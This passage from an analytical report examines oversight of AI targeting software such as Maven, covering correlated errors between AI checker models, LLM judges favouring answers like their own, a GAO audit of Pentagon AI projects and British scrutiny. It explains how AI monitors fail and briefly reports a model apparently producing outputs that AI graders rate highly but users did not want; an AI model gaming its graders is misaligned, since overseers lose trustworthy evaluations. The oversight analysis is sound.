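| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 17% |
| **Wrong targets without a flag** | **5** | **30** |
| Share of unflagged targets that are wrong | 0.6% | 3.4% |

Even the good checker is wrong about two flags in three, which is acceptable if people have time to follow up every flag. At ten minutes each, 140 flags take about 23 hours, or 70 minutes for each member of a team of 20. Checking all 1,000 targets by hand would take 167 hours. But analysts who find that most flags are false may start to dismiss them. If they wrongly dismiss nine of the 45 correct flags, 14 errors remain instead of five.

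The weaker checker still removes 20 errors, but its overall effect depends on how people use the time it saves. Suppose analysts without a checker would catch 60 percent of the errors, leaving 20. If they continue to review every target, and their mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, only 12 errors remain. If they review only flagged targets, at least 30 remain, which is 10 more than without the checker.

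The two columns would look similar to the people using the tool, who would see 140 flags in one case and 115 in the other but could not see the wrong targets it failed to flag.

### How two models come to share mistakes

A simple measure called error consistency shows how a catch rate can fall this far. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as:

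k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means the share of cases that two models both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 sites as military or civilian with 90 percent accuracy. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be expected to both be right on 81 percent of sites and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. The second model would correctly classify 90 of the 100 sites the first got wrong. If they are instead both wrong on the same 60 sites, they are both right on 860 and agree on 920, so k is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. The second model can then correct only 40 of the first model's 100 errors, though its accuracy is unchanged.

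The number of disagreements also falls, from 180 to 80. A commander might take this drop as a sign that the data had improved.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probabilities the models give. On that measure, the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results from two public rankings based on multiple-choice exam questions. In the ranking run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In Stanford's HELM, which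 had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

Buying the checker from another company makes shared errors less likely, but an auditor can't rely on it to rule them out. In the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. In the HELM data, this agreement was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for an average pair. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

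Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the correct answer, the study counts that as a shared error. A targeting test scored against an outdated target database would have the same flaw.

These percentages also differ from the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose a detector mislabels 50 vehicles, choosing among "launcher", "truck", "tanker" and "bus", and a second model also mislabels 25 of them. If both models give the same wrong label in 60 percent of those cases, 15 errors pass unnoticed. In the other ten, the models disagree, so the vehicle is flagged even though both are wrong. With only two categories, "military" and "civilian", two wrong models always agree, so all 25 errors would pass.

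A test from October 2026 suggests that a vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions.

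For targeting, that last figure is a reason to treat a dissenting model as a warning instead of outvoting it. The majority was wrong on 15.7 percent of the legal questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent. On the remaining 14.1 percent, at least one model was right but outvoted. Sending every split decision to a person would have flagged all of those errors. It would also have flagged many questions the majority got right, so an armed force would need to count these false alarms before adopting such a rule.

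### Models that favor answers like their own

A checker often has to evaluate a written assessment, such as a summary of why a site is military, instead of choosing a label. Researchers call a model that does this a judge. Earlier studies found that judges prefer their own writing, and the usual remedy is to use a different model from the one that wrote the assessment.

Goel and colleagues tested that remedy with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 questions. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The judge decided whether each written answer was right without seeing the solution. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between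 score and similarity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The researchers adjusted for accuracy, since more accurate models might resemble a good judge simply because both are usually right. The correlation weakened but remained, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. In one example, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent on the multiple-choice questions against the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

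Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. An old checker might therefore reject good corrections from a newer detector. The researchers advise testing each combination of model and judge against known correct answers.

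A judge model that shares the detector's mistakes could also undo a person's correction. If an analyst has changed the software's label from "launcher" to "milk tanker", the judge might change it back.

A model can also learn which outputs judges rate highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 seems very good at producing such outputs for an AI grader, though they may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to treat an AI judge's high rating of a target summary as proof that the summary is right.

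### From exam questions to targets

None of these studies used classified files, satellite images or target lists. Most of the evidence comes from text questions with a fixed set of answers, and the models in the two 2025 studies are now old. The studies' exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to Maven.

The general finding probably carries over to targeting, because the same causes exist there. Companies train models on similar material, and pictures of some foreign missiles are so scarce that several detectors may have learned from the same few. An enemy also tries to cause shared mistakes, which people who write exam questions rarely do. A good decoy launcher is meant to fool every observer, human or machine.

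Kim and colleagues ran one experiment closer to military work, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. A résumé, like a target file, is an incomplete record that somebody has to interpret. They then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75 to the power of 20) if the choices had been unrelated. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap doesn't measure error alone. But it shows that 20 model-based reviews can amount to far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

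Carryover is less of a concern for simple checks, because a program that compares dates works the same way on a target record as on a library record. The more judgment a check requires, the more it needs testing on the armed force's own cases, including the kinds of terrain, sensors and records found in actual use.

### A second model or a second source

Two models given the same wrong record can reach the same wrong conclusion without any error in reasoning. The detector marked the milk tanker as a launcher, and only some of the possible checks on that label would bring in new facts.

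| Check on the tanker | New facts about it | Mistakes it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same image again | None | Random variation in the output |
| Different model, same image | None | Mistakes peculiar to the first model |
| Same model, image from another angle | Yes | A misleading view |
| Different model, new angle, label hidden | Yes | Both of the above, and deference to the label |
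| Delivery records from the dairy | Yes | A wrong assumption about what the vehicle is |

Suppose a second model reads the same records for the list with 50 wrong targets in 1,000 and approves every target. The list is still 5 percent wrong. Now suppose that new images reveal 40 of the 50 errors and raise doubts about 95 of the 950 correct targets. Of the 865 targets that pass, 10 are wrong, or 1.2 percent.

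The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope to reduce errors by connecting the military's digital systems and adding more AI. Connecting the systems would have shown the 2019 note to any person or AI system that reviewed the school. Without that connection, additional AI would have had only the old record to work with. Outdated data is not limited to Iran, since target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

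The New Indian Express concludes from Minab that targeting systems may need mechanisms to challenge the assumptions behind their recommendations. A language model can do part of this by listing what would have to be true for a site to be military and generating a request for evidence on each point. For the school, one request might be for who last saw naval personnel there, and when. This would be useful even if the model could not supply the answer, because a planner would notice that nobody else could supply it either.

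New sources also need tracing, since a label on a public map may come from the same old report as the one in the target database. When no independent source exists, the checker should report "no independent evidence" rather than "no problem found", which people may mistake for a good result.

### Who checks the checker

If Maven needs a checker because software makes mistakes, so does every checker. Adding a second checker helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also catches 90 percent of errors, it would reduce the five remaining errors to an average of 0.5, but the two checkers together would wrongly flag about 180 correct targets instead of 95. If the second checker misses the same kinds of errors as the first and catches only one of the five, leaving four, analysts would still have to review many of the extra flags.

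Testers can measure an AI checker against answers that people have established by other means. For instance, they could insert 100 wrong targets into an exercise. If the checker finds 90, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 82 and 95 percent. The rate may not hold for other kinds of error, since a checker might find every record with two digits swapped in its coordinates and still miss buildings that have changed use.

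AI checkers can do well when tested against human reviewers. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test in which AI agents produced financial models, slides and reports. An AI grader marked each piece of work against about 150 criteria that bankers had written. It agreed with human reviewers 88.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other (84.6 percent). The grader ran on one of Google's Gemini models and may have favored Google's models somewhat, but not enough to put one first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none of the tasks.

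The list of criteria probably explains much of this success, because asking whether a spreadsheet's totals add up leaves less room for a shared misconception than asking whether the work is good. In targeting, "Is there an image from the past 30 days?" and "Does the site have its own entrance?" are better questions for a checker than "Is this a valid target?" A checker that agrees with people can still be wrong, as the reviewers at Minab were when they all agreed with each other.

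Two different checks can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose an AI checker finds 40 wrong targets on a list, and analysts who cannot see its results find 30, including 24 that the checker also found. The checker found 80 percent of the errors the analysts found. If it found 80 percent of all errors, the list contains 50. Together, the checker and the analysts found 46, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the easy errors, more than four remain.

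Someone outside Palantir should do these measurements. The company has made no public commitment to that under the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies promised to work with external auditors. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Sankar says that the accord was for companies that make AI models, that Palantir doesn't make them, and that nobody asked it to join. Auditors hired under the accord could therefore examine a model that runs inside Maven without testing the checker built around it.

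In the same interview, Sankar compared AI to a car, saying the manufacturer is responsible for a defect and the driver for driving into a neighbor's house. By that standard, a checker that misses far more errors than its maker promised is defective. The Pentagon could hold Palantir responsible for such a defect only if the contract stated what share of errors the checker should catch and described the cases on which to measure it.

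## The US audit of ten Pentagon AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is the outside body best placed to examine targeting software in the United States. On October 14, 2026, it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon manages its AI projects, some of which find targets. The GAO found too few oversight staff and uneven safeguards, but it did not measure how often any of the software was wrong.

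### How GAO gets its work and its evidence

GAO carries out reviews that a law or committee report calls for, or that committee leaders request. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill called for this review of how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. Only Congress can remove GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term, so a defense secretary who dislikes a report cannot fire the person in charge of it.

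Federal law gives GAO the right to see agencies' records. If an agency refuses, GAO can sue, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could matter for Maven because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Maven's image models. But the agency answered GAO's latest survey, so the exception doesn't completely block GAO's access to information from intelligence agencies.

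Evidence from contractors may become harder to get. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* notes that in late 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work. It is unclear whether this instruction covers requests from GAO.

GAO can give Congress information that it doesn't publish. It issued a sensitive report on the Pentagon's AI strategies in February 2022, and a month later released a public version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that omitted what the Pentagon considered sensitive.

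GAO cannot order an agency to follow its recommendations. The agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about them, and GAO lists each one publicly as open or closed. The Pentagon agreed with all seven recommendations in the 2022 report, and GAO has closed six. The remaining one is to issue guidance on which parts of the department do what when they work together on AI. In August 2026, officials estimated that they would finish the guidance by April 2027, five years after GAO recommended it.

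The number of closed recommendations is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become, because a closed recommendation may have achieved little. In 2022, GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon later dropped the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO sensibly recorded the recommendation as implemented.

### What the ten officials answered

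In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo from the deputy defense secretary added six tenets for putting them into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation, and the AI workforce. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, explains that the memo is not a department instruction. A team that ignores the tenets may therefore not be breaking any formal rule.

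GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and each answered for one AI project. The ten were the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* lists some of the projects, including target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels and sensors that help the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle track drones. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders.

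EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest count of the answers.

| Subject | Answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not | How serious they were, and how hard anyone had looked |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 said there were none | Whether the system works well anyway |
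| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know | What staff would measure, and who would act on it |
| Oversight bodies set up or begun in guidance | 9 of 10 | Whether they can stop a project |
| Steps toward oversight activities in guidance | 7 of 10 | Whether anyone has carried them out |

The six officials who had identified risks may be the more careful ones. Any system that recognizes targets can fail in bad weather or when an enemy changes tactics, so a team that has found no risks may not have looked for any. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of these answers.

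The answers about requirements matter because requirements define what the developer must deliver. If none of them mentions traceability, a contractor can fulfill the contract with software that keeps no usable logs, and an investigator will find this out only after a strike. The answers about monitoring matter too, because an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system probably can't say who has the budget or the data to do so.

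Two written answers may be more useful to an auditor than the counts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An auditor who relies on a service's files can't learn what data a model was trained on if the service can't find out itself. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the targeting work takes place.

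One service may also repeat another's mistakes when buying AI. After studying 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, GAO recommended that all four require officials to systematically collect lessons from such purchases.

### Three people for 378 projects

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which took over all oversight of Maven in March 2026, is also in charge of responsible AI. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for the office's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, when the department counted 378 AI projects, or 126 per person. Officials told GAO that the real number was probably higher. The division doesn't have to review each project, because the services and agencies do most of that work. But six of the ten officials surveyed said that sharing tools and good practices would help them, and the division is supposed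 to organize that sharing.

Its forum for doing so, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought cooperation could have eased. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the office's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

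GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter setting out its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the office address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email, but its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a reorganization. The office used to report directly to the deputy defense secretary, but since August 2025 it has been under the department's head of research and engineering. The Pentagon could still meet the staffing recommendation by borrowing experts from elsewhere. It had carried out neither recommendation by October 22, only eight days after the report, and it has until mid-April 2027 to tell Congress what it has done.

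GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. One is the open recommendation from 2022. The other, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, asks the department to assign responsibility for identifying its AI workforce and to set a deadline. Until the Pentagon identifies that workforce, it can't say how many of its people could check a system like Maven.

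### A survey of managers is not a test of software

GAO covered ten of 378 projects, less than 3 percent, and warned that its results do not apply to the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. The answers were 14 months old when GAO published them. They predate the Iran war and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, although GAO updated its descriptions of the projects through March 2026.

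The larger limitation is that officials were describing their own projects. Suppose one launcher detector has an oversight board, a monitoring plan and requirements that match every tenet, but wrongly marks 6 percent of civilian vehicles as launchers. Another has none of these safeguards but wrongly marks 1 percent. The survey answers would correctly show that the first project is better managed, even though it would put six times as many civilians at risk when scanning the same number of vehicles.

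Still, a management review can find faults that a model test would miss. GAO pointed out deficiencies in the target database six years before the Minab strike, and no test of Maven's models would have revealed them. The findings about staff and meetings are also better evidence than the survey answers about risk, because an auditor can check those findings against personnel lists and minutes.

GAO already has a more thorough method. Its AI accountability framework, published in 2021, has four parts, which Petersen (2025), in *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA*, describes as governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each part sets out key practices for an auditor to check. For the launcher detector, an auditor would ask:

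- who can switch it off (governance);
- where its training images came from (data);
- how often it is wrong in each kind of terrain (performance);
- who would notice if it got worse (monitoring).

The survey's headline results mostly concern governance and monitoring, so they leave the data and performance questions largely unanswered.

GAO has used the framework on a single civilian system, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to detect personal information in cybersecurity data. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully adopted four of the 11 practices GAO examined and partly adopted five. The two it had not adopted were documenting where the data came from and assessing whether they were reliable. Auditors who checked the source and reliability of the records in Maven would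 have had a good chance of finding that many of the Iranian ones were out of date.

Even this method mainly shows whether an agency measures its software's performance. An auditor could find a complete set of test reports and approve the practice without noticing that every test image came from the desert. To measure the errors, GAO would have to run the software on cases with known answers or have an independent tester do it.

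It would also need a complete list of systems to choose from. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. Officials said they would fix that in a later phase, and GAO closed its recommendation after the department produced a plan for the inventory. If the list still omits classified targeting software, a random sample from it would miss the systems most relevant to this report.

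### The Pentagon's own testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to measure performance. Congress created the post in 1983, partly because lawmakers did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions. For Maven, analysts might work a night shift with cloudy images while testers count how many of its wrong marks the analysts accept. The director reports to the defense secretary and sends Congress an annual report, which makes the office more independent than a program's own testers.

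But the secretary controls the office's staffing. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote that the office did redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the office lost about half its staff just as the Pentagon was adopting software that changes far more often than a missile and so needs more frequent testing.

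*GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's weapon testing policies with the methods of leading technology companies and made 13 recommendations. The policies did not provide for involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, keeping detailed digital models of a system, or collecting users' feedback throughout. GAO recommended these methods because they help companies deliver complex products faster.

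### The argument for speed

Hegseth thinks delay is the greater danger. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he called staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years unacceptable. He said the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", presumably meaning AI that does not behave exactly as its users intend. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that he told a defense forum on December 5 that a military which accepts "the bare minimum" risks future defeat.

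This view has serious arguments in its favor. If China's forces can find American launchers in minutes while American analysts need hours, American troops may die because of the delay. A council that meets a few times a year cannot review every 90-day revision of Maven. An imperfect detector can also be safer for civilians than an exhausted analyst looking through hours of video.

But Hegseth is comparing two risks, and the Pentagon has published very little about the size of the second. Fielding a detector early may be reasonable if it is wrong about one mark in 100, but a detector that is wrong about half of them may waste more time than it saves. Only testing can distinguish these cases. Some safeguards would also cause almost no delay. A query for outdated records on the first-day target list for Iran would have taken minutes, and it is not clear that leaving seven posts empty saves any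 time.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan assumes that responsible AI speeds up adoption, because troops will use software they trust. Special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven because they didn't trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. GAO uses the same reasoning, but it does not present a comparison showing that better-governed projects reached troops sooner.

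The January strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI." According to GAO, the term now includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses, and the strategy makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. An auditor who checks a project against "responsible AI" must therefore say whether the criteria come from 2021 or 2026. A model without such restrictions could meet the new standard and still lack the traceability that the older principles require.

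### What Congress has enacted and what is still pending

The annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing the department's AI models. This is another large task for an office that already can't fill its posts. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't cover decision-support software, so the Pentagon can field a system like Maven without a waiver.

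The House Armed Services Committee wants to close that gap in the act for fiscal 2027. Its version would extend the directive to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". Clark says conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas nobody can really follow how an AI system reaches its decisions. He overstates the checks in conventional planning, since a chain of people approved the school in Minab as a target. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports legislative oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the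 rules as the software improves.

| Measure | Would it cover software like Maven? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for assessing AI models | Probably its models, but not the target records | Law; due June 2027 |
| Notice of waivers from Directive 3000.09 | No | Law |
| Extending the directive to decision support | Yes | In the House committee's bill |
| Records of how AI contributed to an attack | Probably | In the Senate committee's draft |

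The House wording would make the Pentagon write guidelines, but guidelines alone do not oblige anyone to report a mistake. To be useful, a reporting duty would need a broad definition of an incident. If it covered only confirmed civilian deaths, the Pentagon would not have to report a milk tanker that an analyst removed from the target list just before the strike. Such near misses are more common than wrong strikes and could reveal the same fault before anyone dies. The definition would also have to include data errors, or a unit could avoid reporting Minab by arguing that the software had worked as intended.

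The two 2027 provisions in the table are not yet law. Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* on November 28 that lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill. A week later, some senators were demanding changes to it over military cooperation with Israel. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected agreement on the bill at the same time as the defense spending bill, and the two chambers still disagreed about spending. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, both provisions lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

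The new Congress is likely to press the Pentagon harder. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and they have promised what Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls "intense oversight" of the Pentagon. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and two other senators had already written to the administration in September, concerned that agencies were putting the rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance.

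The Pentagon's unreleased report on the Minab strike will be an early test. Democrats could only ask for it while in the minority, but from January they will chair the committees and can subpoena it. They can also withhold money, as Congress did in the fiscal 2026 act, which held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the defense committees unedited video of American strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar condition could get the Minab report to the committees, though not necessarily to the public, because parts of it are probably classified. The committees could then press for a public version without the classified details, like the one GAO produced in 2022.

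## British parliamentary scrutiny and European oversight of secret systems

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence checks its AI against its own rules, and Parliament mostly sees summaries of the results. The Netherlands and Norway let outside inspectors into the computer systems of their secret services. Although neither country created its inspectors to examine targeting software, the inspectors have spent years working on how to check secret systems and report on them in public, which a targeting auditor would also have to do.

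### The ministry's rules and who approves a risk

Under five principles adopted in 2022, the Ministry of Defence must assess how its AI affects people, make someone responsible for each system, ensure that users understand it well enough, reduce bias and other harm, and show that it is reliable. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a ministry directive known as JSP 936, turns these principles into instructions. It covers software that only advises people as well as autonomous weapons, so it lacks the gap that the House committee wants to close in the American directive.

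Some of the directive's rules address problems seen in Iraq and Iran. Documents and images produced with AI must be labelled as such, which would help an investigator find out whether software had contributed to a strike. Where software advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and where those came from, although the directive uses "should" for good practice and only "must" for obligations.

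The directive accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It relies on testing instead, stating that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Developers must set performance targets for the conditions in which a system will operate, and show that it meets them.

One target the directive allows is performance "globally at least equivalent" to whatever the system replaces. Such an overall comparison can hide bias. Suppose analysts wrongly mark 4 percent of civilian vehicles in each of two regions, and a new detector wrongly marks 2 percent in one and 6 percent in the other. If both regions have the same number of civilian vehicles, the detector matches the analysts overall, but drivers in the second region are 50 percent more likely to be wrongly marked than before. The ministry would have to catch this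 through the directive's separate requirement to look for harmful bias.

Who approves a system depends on its ethical risk. The armed services and other parts of the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to a defense-wide committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister.

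The weak point is that staff rate the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. The main safeguard for targeting software is human review, so a team that assumes analysts will catch nearly every false positive could rate a detector as a moderate risk and keep the decision within its own service. At Minab, several layers of review existed and none of them worked. An auditor should ask what the rating would be without the safeguards, and then ask for evidence that each safeguard works.

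### What the ministry publishes

Each part of the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and have its board send the second permanent secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The public summary, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers 17 organizations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, in about ten pages. It names no targeting system and gives no error rates.

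In their statements, all the officers described a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. The ministry calls its work on responsible AI "formative". It also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers can't check this without knowing what the activity is.

Even the full statements might disappoint an auditor, because the senior officers make sure that somebody else has a process for testing and certifying individual systems, rather than doing it themselves. The survey of American project officials had the same limitation.

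The Ministry of Defence also has an AI ethics panel that includes outside critics. Its published *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a discussion of how the process for urgent purchases might have to change when AI is involved. This matters because testing is most likely to suffer in urgent wartime purchases. But the panel gives advice and doesn't inspect systems. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for project teams developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

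### The Lords inquiry and what followed

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The committee's report, published that December, contained 36 conclusions and recommendations. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and that the committee had not yet seen the transparency and openness to challenge that the Ministry of Defence claimed. Drone Wars UK pointed out that the committee's members came from the political and military establishment, so the ministry could hardly dismiss them as opponents of the armed forces.

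The committee wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment. It also concluded that the government should put its slogan into practice, improve public understanding and give Parliament a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

The UK government replied in February 2024 with its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. It agreed that nobody can delegate accountability for military effects to a machine, and promised to comply with the law and develop norms with allies. Computer Weekly reports that the government was reluctant to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons or commit to international legal instruments controlling them. When the Lords debated the committee's report that April, some peers wanted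 much more caution, and others wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

JSP 936 was published in November 2024, so some of the practical rules the committee had asked for now exist. But much of the argument in Parliament was about weapons that attack by themselves. A larger role for Parliament in decisions about those weapons would not necessarily extend to software that ranks targets for a person to approve.

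Later parliamentary work has focused more on capacity than on particular systems. A House of Commons report examined AI skills and expertise in British defense. The Lords committee has not reopened its inquiry, and in August 2026 House of Lords pages listed no current work for the committee.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain has started to build a system with a similar purpose to Maven's. The Digital Targeting Web will connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the armed forces, with AI helping people to assess and prioritize targets. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025 and promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. A May 2026 briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the project and gives hypothetical examples. In one, a radar detects what may be an enemy tank, a drone confirms it, and the system matches the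 tank to the best nearby weapon. After Minab, an auditor would ask whether the drone's operator had seen the label "tank" before confirming the target.

The Web has no planned final version. Asked in January 2026 when it would be complete, the defense minister Luke Pollard declined to give a date, saying that Britain's ability to target must evolve constantly (Ministry of Defence, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). That makes military sense, but an audit that waits for the finished system will never begin. Pollard also said that a new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office will coordinate the work across the forces. That office would be an obvious place to keep a single list of the Web's parts and their versions.

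Much of the Web will come from existing projects, such as the Army's Asgard. Troops took a prototype of Asgard to an exercise in Estonia in 2025. Several companies will supply the parts. POST warns that older, separate systems may be hard to connect, and that the underlying digital infrastructure is behind schedule. These problems affect delivery, but a missing connection between two databases can also put people at risk, as Minab showed.

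RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* identifies a "dearth of outcome metrics" as one threat to delivery. The lack of these metrics also makes oversight harder. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* describes the aim as fighting fast enough to overmatch adversaries. If the ministry mainly measures speed, its figures, like those for Maven, will show little about outcomes.

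### What a select committee can find out

A select committee can call witnesses, ask for documents, appoint specialist advisers and publish its conclusions. It usually has no access to classified records and no engineers who could run a model. If a minister testifies that a person approves every target, members can ask how long each approval takes, but they can't check the answer against the logs.

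They could still learn more by asking narrower questions. The ministry should be able to say how many AI systems it rated as critical last year, how many it withdrew from use, and whether anyone other than the developer had tested each targeting tool. None of those answers would help an enemy much. If the ministry refused to give even the totals, the committee would learn something about how the ministry interprets its commitment to transparency.

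Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a parliamentary body with access to secret information, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the law generally bars it from examining ongoing operations unless the government agrees. Targeting software run by the Army would not fit clearly within that remit.

### Inspectors inside the Dutch and Norwegian services

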